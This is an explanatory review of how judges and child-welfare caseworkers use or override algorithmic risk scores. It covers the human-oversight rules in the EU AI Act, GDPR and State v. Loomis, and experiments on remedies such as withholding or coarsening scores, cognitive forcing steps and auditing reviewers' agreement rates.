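Judges set scores aside when the scores clashed with their own view of the charge. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old man arrested with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose long criminal record gave him a high score. She saw no reason to impose the strictest conditions. She also thought scores missed some dangers, such as guns with extended magazines. Several months later, in a case involving such a magazine, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low score. She ordered the client detained.

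### Scores as cover

Many judges told Esthappan that they feared releasing someone who would then hurt somebody. They had no comparable fear of jailing a harmless person. Judges in one county said they didn't want to see their decision in the next day's newspaper, and judges in two of the four counties also had to stand for reelection.

Scores gave judges some protection against objections to their decisions. Most of the hearings that Esthappan watched opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score didn't support the decision a judge wanted to make, the judge would say "despite" the score and add a few words about the case. Judge Hall admitted citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed, such as setting bond when the victim wanted the defendant locked up.

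In these interviews, judges themselves describe the fear of blame, which supports Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results. Judge Thomas said he did not care what the public thought of his decisions, but he did care if people thought he was not paying attention. The mock jurors blamed radiologists for a similar fault, careless reading.

Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. The evidence that judges invoke scores selectively is stronger than the evidence that they do so to justify harshness. In Judge Hall's example, the score supported leniency, and Judge Garcia's two examples go in opposite directions. Esthappan did not measure how often judges cited scores for detention and for release, and acknowledges that the interviews cannot show how scores affect outcomes.

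Using a score also threatened judges' legitimacy. Some judges doubted that the tools were fair, for example because the tools counted unemployment or an unfinished education against defendants. Judges trusted the scores less in the county where they barely knew the staff who prepared them.

### Stated reasons and real causes

People often do not know what influenced them. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who had seen a score weighed risk differently in their decisions from those who had not, but both groups described their priorities in much the same way. A judge who says that a score is only one tool among many may believe it and still be wrong. The Douglas County transcripts record what workers said at the time, so they avoid errors of memory, but workers can still be mistaken about their reasons.

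The caseworkers also knew that researchers were filming them, and one mentioned it during a meeting. Eiermann and colleagues think self-censorship was unlikely because the workers chatted freely about their hobbies. This is only partly reassuring, since someone can chat about hobbies and still take more care than usual over a tool under study. The judges were volunteers and made up 44% of those handling such hearings in the four courts. Those who declined may feel differently about scores.

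Both studies cover few places. The caseworkers come from a single county that had just started using its tool, and Eiermann and colleagues warn that more experience or better training might change the results. Some of the behavior also occurs elsewhere. Cheng and Stapleton (2022) studied how hotline workers in Allegheny County use their score. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) cites this and other fieldwork for the finding that caseworkers try to guess which facts drive a score and sometimes game the tool to help their clients.

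### Is it a mistake to prefer the story?

The caseworkers and judges mostly trusted their reading of the case over the score. Whether this is a bias is disputed.

The first argument against these reasons comes from the story model, which holds that people trust a coherent account whether or not it predicts anything. The Douglas County teams also used a double standard. Workers called the score unreliable for ignoring the new report only when they disagreed with it, though the omission would make it just as unreliable when they agreed. Some of their objections were about data the tool did not use. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who did worst were those most influenced by facts that the algorithm did not use and that predicted little.

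A detail must also be strong evidence to justify ignoring an extreme score. One Douglas County team dismissed a report of neglect with a score of 19, partly because the child did not seem malnourished and had soap to wash with. If a score of 19 means a 30% chance of removal, such details would have to be about eight times as common in families that keep their children as in families that lose them to lower this child's chance to 5%, roughly the level of a low score. Access to soap probably doesn't differ that much between the two groups.

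But the story may contain facts that the score lacks. The Douglas County tool did not use the new allegation. Suppose that 4 out of 100 children with a low score are in serious danger, and that a doctor reports an unexplained fracture for 2 of those 4 and for 2 of the other 96. Half of the children with a fracture are then in danger, although their score, which leaves out the fracture, puts their risk at 4%. A team that followed the score for these children would be making a serious mistake.

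Workers may also be judging something different from what the tool predicts. The tool predicts removal from home, while the team must decide whether an allegation warrants an investigation. When workers dismissed a report because the family already had a social worker, they thought another investigation would add little, but they were not disputing the risk.

Moon and colleagues used caseworkers' written notes and standard risk questionnaires from an agency in the Midwest to predict which children would not return to their parents. A model using only questionnaire scores identified 16.7% of these children, and a model using only the topics in the notes identified 35.7%. Neither was much use, since guessing "not reunified" at random for half the children would have identified about 50%.

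This is weak evidence against stories, though. The model reduced thousands of notes to 19 topics, which removes most of what makes them stories. The percentages may also come from very few children, since 16.7% is one in six and 35.7% is five in fourteen. Caseworkers write these notes partly as evidence for the court that decides whether a child goes home, so even a strong link between notes and outcomes might show only that the court listened to the caseworker.

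### What a person deserves

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat offers a different defense of stories, based on fairness, in a 2023 article in *Sociological Theory* that Esthappan draws on. Her argument does not depend on stories making predictions more accurate.

Kiviat argues that to calculate a score, a system has to treat a person as a case, a set of recorded attributes that it can compare with other people's. A story presents the same person as someone with motives, whose circumstances change over time. She connects these two views to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative justice, which means treating similar people alike, and noncomparative justice, which means giving a person what they are due, whatever happens to anyone else. If judges sent every jaywalker to prison for ten years, they would treat all jaywalkers equally but still treat each of them unjustly.

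Records are well suited to judging comparative justice, but to judge noncomparative justice, people often need to know how something came about. An unpaid medical bill might help predict whether someone will repay a loan. But many people think it unfair to count the bill against a patient who was unconscious when the hospital treated them, and they explain why by telling the patient's story.

Kiviat thinks that a full judgment of fairness needs both stories and statistics. Nobody could discover a racial disparity in thousands of bail decisions by reading life stories one at a time, and she notes that stories can bring bias back in.

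Her argument applies most clearly to sentencing and is weaker in bail hearings where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. Even there, it can justify objecting to what goes into a score. Judge Williams could accept that unemployment predicts new arrests and still think it wrong to jail someone for being unemployed.

But the argument does not support a caseworker who says that a score is too high. The caseworker is predicting what will happen to a child, and that prediction can be wrong however well the caseworker understands the family. Most of the explanations in the Douglas County transcripts were predictions of this kind.

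### Telling useful context from rationalization

Timing can help to separate sincere reasons from those made up to explain a score away. A worker who mentions a doctor's report before seeing the score cannot have made up that reason in response to the score. Judge Garcia told Esthappan about extended magazines months before overriding a low score because of one, so her reason was probably sincere, though a sincere reason can still be a poor predictor of danger.

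Another test is whether people apply a reason consistently. Researchers could show teams the same file with either a high or a low score and count how often the teams complain that the tool ignores recent events. If the complaint appears only when the score is unwelcome, it is probably a rationalization.

Neither test shows whether the reason leads to better decisions. To find that out, researchers need to know what happened to the children. Removal from home is a poor measure, because an agency that dismisses a report is less likely to remove the child, which makes the dismissal look correct. Injuries treated in hospital are a better measure, because they depend less directly on the agency's decision.

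*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial that randomized whether child-protection workers could see a risk score. An early abstract, in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), reports that access to the score reduced hospitalizations for child injuries by 32%. Surprisingly, workers who could see the score investigated more of the children it rated as low-risk, and fewer of those it rated as high-risk, than workers who could not. An analysis of the workers' discussion notes suggested that having the score let them concentrate on other important features of the allegation.

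If that is right, some departures from a score reflect useful context. In Northampton County, by contrast, supervisors acted more often on the highest scores, and later maltreatment referrals fell. The extra foster placements may explain part of that fall, since a child who has left home is less likely to be named in a new report about that home.

Both trials compare workers who had a score with workers who did not. Both groups had the same stories to go on, but children did worse when the worker had no score, so the stories alone were not enough. Neither comparison shows which departures from the score were right. To find out, an agency would have to record the reason for each departure when the worker makes it, then compare later injuries among children with similar scores.

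## What oversight rules assume about the human reviewer

Most officials who use risk scores can override them, and many governments rely on that power to protect people from a system's errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to test how people would work with an algorithm before adopting it.

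### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes some uses in criminal proceedings, education and asylum. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must enable the people who oversee them to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
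- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system

Providers must do this only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, but sets no measure of success, such as the share of errors they should catch. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, but not to risk scores. Under that rule, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

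Article 26(2) applies to deployers, the organizations that use a system. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide to the law, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing them on August 2, 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how lawmakers rushed through a postponement just before that date. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules start on December 2, 2027, for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those in criminal justice, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly,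 but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A European court could therefore keep using an existing risk score until then without meeting Article 14.

The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI and need only take measures to support that knowledge.

### The right to human intervention

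Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. Where the law allows such a decision, they can ask for human intervention, in which a person reviews the decision afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that no guidance exists on how to judge the quality of this review.

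The wording of Article 22 would not cover most of the risk scores discussed so far, because a judge or caseworker makes the final decision. Green points out that an agency could avoid the restriction by having someone approve whatever the system produces. European and British regulators have tried to close this loophole by saying that human involvement must be meaningful and that rubber-stamping does not count. They also warn that a decision may count as automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often.

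### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. The trial judge had ruled out probation for Loomis partly because the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The opinion, in a copy published by California Courts (2024), requires any presentence report with a COMPAS score to include four warnings:

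- the tool is proprietary, and this has been a reason for not disclosing how it weighs its factors
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- agencies must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change

The court also held that a score cannot determine a sentence and cautioned judges that scores identify high-risk groups, "not a particular high-risk individual". It expected judges to use their discretion and cited state guidance that predicts staff will disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases.

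The caution about groups is accurate, but it could lead a judge to conclude that the score is irrelevant to this defendant and rely on his story instead, which would be base-rate neglect.

### Three assumptions

The European and Wisconsin rules can catch errors only if some assumptions about the reviewer are true.

| What the rules provide | Where | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
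| Awareness | Article 14, *Loomis* | People who know about a bias or flaw use the score better |
| Permission to override | Article 14, GDPR, *Loomis* | People mostly override the outputs that are wrong |
| Responsibility for the decision | Article 14, GDPR, *Loomis* | Disagreeing with the system costs the reviewer nothing extra |

### Do warnings help?

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the *Loomis* warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, perhaps because few estimates crossed the decision threshold. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

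Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings more effective. Simpler language made essentially no difference, even when they also told participants how inaccurate the predictions were. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them the outcomes had a small effect. When they added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less often, but tended to reject it when it was closer to the truth.

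A general warning can make a reader less accurate because it doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Suppose a tool is right about 65 of 100 defendants, and a warning leads a reader to reject 20 of its yes-or-no predictions at random. About 13 of those 20 were right and 7 were wrong, so the reader gets about 59 correct answers instead of 65. The warning helps only if more than half of the rejected predictions are wrong.

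This arithmetic is also a reason not to judge oversight by how often the reviewer disagrees with the algorithm. A reviewer who overrode one prediction in five at random would look independent but make the decisions worse.

The experiment is a limited test of the law. The participants were not judges, and they decided on bail, whereas *Loomis* concerned sentencing. The *Loomis* warnings are also about flaws in the tool, while Article 14 is about the reader's own tendency to rely on it. Green cites research more relevant to Article 14, in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system, though training reduced some aspects of it. So awareness may help a little, but it is a weak safeguard by itself.

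### Permission and its price

The evidence on the second assumption is mixed. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city chose the wrong cases to override, while hotline workers in Allegheny County mostly chose the right ones. Permission to override probably helps most when reviewers, like the hotline workers, have good information that the system lacks, but Article 14 does not require agencies to provide such information.

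Reviewers also differ in how they use their discretion. In a 2023 version of the Kentucky study, Albright found that recommending leniency widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

The third assumption looks doubtful. If recommendations shield judges from blame, as Albright argues, a judge who departs from one loses that protection. Article 26(2) requires that reviewers have the authority to disagree, but that authority does not protect them from a supervisor's anger or a critical newspaper story, or reduce the loss aversion that McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

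Agencies sometimes make it harder to override a score. Hotline workers, for example, needed a supervisor's approval to skip some investigations. Such rules may prevent careless overrides, but they also discourage good ones.

### Which biases does the Act cover?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found no explanation in the Act's legislative history for why it names only this one.

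Loss aversion could fall within the Act's wording if it makes a reviewer follow a recommendation too readily. But awareness is a poor remedy, because loss aversion can sway a reviewer who understands the risk. For example, a judge might correctly put a defendant's risk at 15% and still jail him out of reluctance to go against the system.

The Act also covers framing to some extent, because providers must supply suitable interfaces and help people interpret the output correctly. A regulator could use this to object to a screen that leads caseworkers to read 8 out of 20 as a medium risk. Objecting to "20 out of 100" in place of "20%" would be harder, since both are accurate and neither of the reactions they produce is clearly correct.

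Oversight rules cover narrative reasoning the least, because it often leads people to rely too little on a score. Article 14 guarantees reviewers the power to disregard a score, and a caseworker who understands the score but prefers the family's story is using that power.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the focus on automation bias could lead reviewers to reject more good advice, because a provider might comply by designing its system to cast doubt on its own output. They also point out that the provider has to make reviewers aware of the bias, while the deployer controls some of its causes, such as workload. Enforcement will be difficult too, because one decision cannot prove that a reviewer was biased, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI, and that both providers and deployers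 be accountable.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green argues that oversight policies fail to help and also do harm. If people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to oversee it makes a flawed tool look safe. Officials and companies can then promote the algorithm as better than people, and answer critics by saying a person checks it.

Green's main example is *Loomis*. The court worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate and biased, but allowed it because judges could use their discretion. It also upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences. This is a fair criticism of the court's reason for upholding the sentence, but not of the whole opinion. The court said that a score could not be the deciding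 factor, which still allows it some influence, and listed uses such as keeping low-risk offenders out of prison.

The policies also shift blame to front-line staff. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system are more responsible than those who operated it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that such failures are often outside the reviewer's control and that the law should avoid making reviewers scapegoats.

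Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency publish a written justification, with evidence that people can oversee this particular tool and that it improves their decisions. Developers would test the tool in experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. Agencies would monitor the results after adoption. The proposal would also ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police.

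The laboratory test is the weak point because participants have little reason to fear blame. A tool could pass the test and still fail in a courtroom where judges are afraid to override it. The monitoring Green also wants would therefore matter at least as much as the tests beforehand.

### Replies to Green

One reply to Green is that his evidence counts against badly designed oversight and leaves open whether better oversight would work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes judging oversight by whether it reduces risk, and considers how the system's design, the reviewer and the working environment help or hinder oversight. Green agrees that some improvement is likely and that its extent is an open question. He adds that even perfect oversight would not justify a tool that is unjust when it works as intended.

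Other replies do not depend on accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a human can serve many purposes in an automated system, such as correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the person affected and being someone to hold accountable. Someone who may lose their liberty has reason to want a decision from a person who can listen to them, explain the decision and answer for the result. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act could reflect a similar choice to put human autonomy first, even if this means occasional human error.

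These are good reasons to keep a human decision-maker, but they still require that person to consider the case. A judge who has five minutes for a hearing and turns straight to the score offers the defendant little dignity. Accountability also requires that the reviewer have control over the decision. Otherwise, the reviewer becomes the scapegoat that Green describes. Human error also often harms the people whose dignity is at stake, such as a harmless defendant who goes to jail because a judge overrode a recommendation to release him.

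Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators first decide what the human is for, then regulate the human and the machine as one system. If a bail judge is there to hear the defendant and answer for the decision, regulators might require longer hearings and written reasons. The court would then need another way to catch errors in the score, such as regular audits.

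## Remedies that have been tested

Besides warnings and permission to override, which leave the score itself unchanged, researchers have tried changing when reviewers see a score, how detailed it is, and what they must do before seeing it. Some of these changes help people who follow a score too closely and others help people who ignore it, so a remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

### Withholding advice

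Withholding advice is meant to reduce the reluctance to override that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. If a recommendation makes some mistakes feel worse, a judge who gets no recommendation can weigh those mistakes as usual. It makes the most sense to withhold advice when the system is least certain, because its advice is least useful then.

McLaughlin and Spiess add a "don't know" message to their earlier example, in which the judge and the system each have a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the system recommends release when its number is in the lowest third, recommends detention when it is in the highest third, and gives the "don't know" message otherwise. With errors weighted as before, a judge with no loss aversion makes mistakes equivalent to 13.3 needless detentions per 100 defendants, down from 20 with two messages. For a judge with λ = 2, the figure falls from 21.6 to 14.0.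 Most of this improvement comes from the extra information in a third message, which would help any judge. The loss-averse judge gains a little more because a recommendation no longer distorts decisions in the middle third.

Withholding a score can help even when it removes information. In another of their examples, the chance of harm is the average of the two numbers, and the judge sees the system's estimate as a percentage. Both kinds of error are equally bad, so the judge should detain when the risk is above 50%. But if a harm counts double for the judge when the score was above 50%, the judge makes about 15 more mistakes per 1,000 defendants than someone using both numbers perfectly would. If the system withholds all scores between 40% and 60%, the excess falls to about 7.

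For a judge who felt no extra penalty, the same policy would add about 3 mistakes per 1,000. The benefit is also small compared with the roughly 333 unavoidable mistakes per 1,000 in this example, and it depends on the judge treating a missing score as neutral. A judge who took a missing score to mean "too dangerous to rate" would in effect treat it as a recommendation to detain.

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) later tested selective advice on 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants, so participants needed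 help only with the last two groups.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The decision the algorithm would make alone | 76.2% |
| Similar advice, withheld for some personality types | 78.8% |
| Redesigned advice, given for every applicant | 81.6% |

The redesigned algorithm excluded engineers when calculating its recommendation for each personality type. For one of the five types, this changed the advice from "hire" to "don't hire". Anyone who followed the new advice blindly would have done worse, but most participants knew to hire the engineers anyway.

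Withholding therefore helped, but better advice on every case helped more. The experiment did not measure loss aversion, and participants had only a $2 bonus at stake. It also gave them a group of cases in which they could be certain of the answer, which judges rarely have. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice failed at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the results for them were too noisy to show much.

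### Choosing the right moment

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) used a task closer to bail decisions, asking 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the risk that defendants would violate their release terms. Each worker judged 50 defendants. One group never saw a risk score. In the other groups, workers might see a score after making an estimate and could then revise it.

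For one group, a second algorithm decided when to show the score. Noti and Chen had trained it on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment to recognize when the score was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. The table uses the same grading as Green and Chen's experiments, where 1 is perfect.

| When participants saw the score | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
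| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the second algorithm expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The score alone reached about 0.80. The last row is an upper limit, since no real system knows the outcome in advance. Withholding the score at random did worse than always showing it, so the benefit came from choosing when to show it. The second algorithm showed the score for 37% of predictions and made the right choice 74% of the time.

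Always showing the score also changed people's first estimates. Participants who never saw a score predicted a risk of 0% in about a tenth of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their average prediction. The score never went as low as 0%, and participants who always saw it almost stopped predicting 0%, while those who saw it selectively continued to do so.

The improvement came with more false negatives, or missed violations. When Noti and Chen counted every estimate above 30% as "high risk", selective advice reduced the false positive rate from 38% to 23% but raised the false negative rate from 42% to 51%. About a third of the defendants violated their terms, so that is roughly 100 fewer false positives and 30 more false negatives per 1,000 defendants. This is a better result only for someone who thinks a false negative is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false positive.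 Someone who cared more about missed violations would also choose a cut-off below 30%, which would change these numbers.

### How silence affects later advice

People may give more weight to advice they receive less often. Among Noti and Chen's participants who saw the score at random times, those who happened to see it less often followed it more closely.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of abstention may depend on how people see themselves. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance with an AI adviser. In one group, the AI advised every time. In the other, participants read that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, and two of the first six decisions came with the message "No advice available". The researchers chose these two at random and made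 sure all the advice was sound, so any difference between the groups came from how people reacted to the AI's abstention.

Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 38% switched to the AI's answer if it had always given advice, compared with 53% if it had sometimes been silent. Among the rest, 73% switched if it had always given advice and 68% if it had sometimes been silent, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have found constant advice tiring, since silence appeared to reduce the mental effort they reported.

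Judges and doctors probably resemble the self-rated experts. If they give a good score too little weight, occasionally withholding it might make them more receptive to it. But if they already defer too much, withholding advice in uncertain cases could make them defer even more in the others, a drawback that McLaughlin and Spiess's model does not include.

### Merging scores into fewer levels

Coarsening means sorting scores into a few ranges and showing the reader only the range. It can help people who, like the radiologists, give a score too little weight.

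Suppose the AI has all the information a loan officer has, so the officer should approve a loan whenever the AI scores the chance of repayment above 50%. Instead, the officer averages the score with their own estimate. If the score is 55% and the officer's estimate is 35%, the average is 45%, and the officer wrongly refuses the loan. Now suppose the system reports only that the score is above 50%, and that such scores average 75%. The officer averages 75% with 35%, gets 55% and approves the loan.

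Coarsening can also cause mistakes. If the score is 95% and the officer's estimate is 15%, the full score leads to an average of 55% and an approval, while the vaguer message leads to an average of 45% and a refusal. Coarsening improves decisions only if the mistakes it prevents matter more than the mistakes it causes.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real applications with known outcomes and earned ten cents for each correct decision. Each made ten decisions under each of five conditions: without AI, with the full score, and with a message on whether the score was above or below a threshold, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the condition.

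The specialists were right 74% of the time when they saw a simpler message based on a 50% cut-off, compared with about 70% with the full score and 68% without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score. With cut-offs of 30% and 70%, they did no better than without AI, so the benefit depended on the choice of cut-off. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, and the specialists had no useful information that it lacked. They still gave their own reading too much weight, though less so with the simpler message.

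The 50% cut-off worked because the experiment treated both kinds of error as equally bad. A court that considers a missed harm four times as bad as a needless detention would need a cut-off of 20%. Choosing the cut-off requires the same value judgment as writing a policy rule. The resulting message is also close to a recommendation, so it could create the reluctance to override that withholding a recommendation is meant to reduce. The experiment could not show whether this would happen in a courtroom, because the loan specialists had no audit or newspaper story to fear.

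*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which shares two researchers with the radiology experiment described earlier, found no such gain from coarsening. People recruited online checked whether statements were true. They were right 68.9% of the time without AI, 72.3% when shown the full probability from GPT-4o, and 72.5% when shown a "stoplight" version with only three levels.

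The experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. The fact-checkers could search the internet and sometimes knew more than the AI, whereas the loan specialists did not. Three levels also preserve more information than two, so they differed less from the full score. Neither experiment suggests that a few well-chosen levels do much harm. This is reassuring for courts, which already use coarse scores such as the PSA's six categories, but their existing cut-offs may still be poor.

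The fact-checking study also provides evidence on withholding scores. People would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI when it was confident, but they outperformed it when it put the probability near 50%, getting about 62% correct. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested a system in which the AI decided the confident cases and people decided the rest. Accuracy was 74.9% if people saw the AI's probability for the remaining cases and 74.7% if they did not. Withholding uncertain scores thus made almost no difference to accuracy, as McLaughlin and Spiess's argument would suggest. But most of the improvement came from letting the AI decide the confident cases, which is not an option where a judge must make every decision.

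### Changing the display

A colored band or a warning symbol can also simplify a score. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention dental software that uses colors for three levels of disease risk, but neither coarsening experiment tested colors. The loan specialists read a sentence, and the fact-checkers saw one of three percentages, which Agarwal and colleagues chose to avoid framing effects. A red band might alarm a judge, as the label "high" seemed to alarm mock jurors, even if it stood for the same range of scores.

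Of the display changes discussed earlier, replacing an order with a flag has better support than describing the risk as a chance of success. McLaughlin and Spiess also argue on theoretical grounds that if the judge can already see the full score, an explicit recommendation, such as an order, adds no information and can only distort the decision.

### Judging first and slowing down

Other remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, target automation bias and anchoring by making people think before they accept advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick judgment. A court could require a judge to record an estimate before seeing the score, or hide the score until the judge asks for it.

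The best-known test of forcing steps is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that these steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. That could matter in a five-minute bail hearing, where a judge has a strong incentive to click through an extra step without thinking.

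*AI Watchdog* cites a study in a setting much closer to risk assessment, in which 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence with biased AI advice. Three different forcing steps failed to reduce the bias, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Perhaps slowing down helps only when further thought can expose the mistake. A doctor may notice a shadow by looking at a scan again, but cannot find out whether a patient will be violent by rereading his file.

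The evidence is also mixed on whether people should consider a case before seeing the algorithm's output. Answering before seeing the score made participants more accurate in Green and Chen's study, but not in Fogliato and colleagues'. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether the loan specialists saw the application or the AI's output first and found no systematic effect on their decisions, although the AI's output came first in only a tenth of cases.

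Making an estimate before seeing the score protects people from bad scores, but it can also make them too attached to their own view to learn from good ones. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants who always saw the score after making an estimate moved only about a third of the way towards it, and their final estimates were less accurate than the score alone. The Douglas County caseworkers, who discussed each report before looking up the score, hardly ever changed their decision after seeing it.

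Asking decision-makers to estimate the risk before they see the score is useful even if it does not improve accuracy. An agency that records the estimate can compare it with the final decision and see what the score changed. If a judge puts the risk at 15% both before and after seeing a recommendation to detain, but detains a defendant they would usually release, the recommendation has probably affected how much risk the judge will accept.

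### Reducing the cost of an override

Changing what a judge sees on the screen does not remove the fear of what happens after a bad release. One proposal is to protect officials from discipline if they gave a sensible reason for an override when they made it. This should stop advice to detain from lowering the level of risk at which a judge detains someone, if fear of a reprimand is the only cause. It would not help if the judge is loss-averse.

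The evidence for protecting judges who override a recommendation is indirect. Albright attributes the Kentucky results to lenient recommendations shielding judges from blame, which suggests that such protection could work. But protecting overrides is a different policy from issuing lenient recommendations, and it cannot stop a newspaper or an election opponent from criticizing a judge.

Requiring a written reason only for overrides can discourage them, because a judge can save time by agreeing with the recommendation. An agency could instead ask for a sentence of explanation for every decision, so that agreeing would no longer mean less paperwork. Judges would then have to write more in routine cases, and they might use a lot of stock phrases.

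Feedback on outcomes made Green and Chen's participants less accurate, and Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that it had only a small effect. Feedback about groups of cases might work better. For example, a judge could learn that only 10 of 50 released defendants whose risk they had put at about 40% were arrested again. This would show that the judge's estimates were too high, which no single outcome can show. However, the feedback would cover only defendants the judge released, and a judge who makes few such estimates would wait a long time for enough cases to be useful.

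### What a 95% agreement rate hides

Agencies need a way to find out whether reviewers catch errors. The simplest measure is how often reviewers agree with the system, but an agency can learn very little from it. Three reviewers who each follow 950 of 1,000 recommendations have the same agreement rate, even if they differ widely in how many of the system's errors they catch.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
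|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations received | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Recommendations overridden | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Errors left among the 950 agreements | 10 | 45 | 160 |

All three agree with 95% of the recommendations, but A catches most errors and B catches few. B also makes decisions worse overall by overriding 45 correct recommendations while fixing only 5 wrong ones.

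An audit of overrides would expose B, because only 10% of B's overrides were justified. It could not distinguish A from C, since 80% of the overrides were justified for both. C's system makes four times as many mistakes as A's, and C agreed with most of them. To find those mistakes, the auditor must also sample agreements. In a random sample of 100 agreements, the auditor should expect to find about 1 error for A, 5 for B and 17 for C.

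Such an audit takes more work than counting overrides, because someone has to review cases in which nobody objected. The auditor also needs a way to decide which recommendations were wrong. A new arrest does not prove that a recommendation to release was a mistake, because a defendant with a 10% risk will sometimes be arrested. If the defendant was kept in jail, there is no outcome to check. An auditor could look for missing or incorrect records, or ask a second official to judge the case without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. But the second method measures agreement between officials, and both may share the same bias.

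Planted test cases avoid some of this difficulty. An agency could mix invented files into a reviewer's work, give some of them scores calculated from incomplete records, and count how many of these faulty scores the reviewer notices. The software fault in Allegheny County accidentally produced a similar test, but with real families. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The agency would also need to plant files with correct scores, because otherwise a reviewer who distrusted every score would appear excellent.

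Planted files take time to write and review, and they work only if reviewers cannot recognize them. They are easiest to use where officials decide from paperwork, as many of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did, because a court cannot easily invent a defendant who has to answer questions at a hearing. Planted files also cannot show whether an official predicts danger better than a correctly calculated score, because an invented defendant has no later behavior to compare with the prediction.
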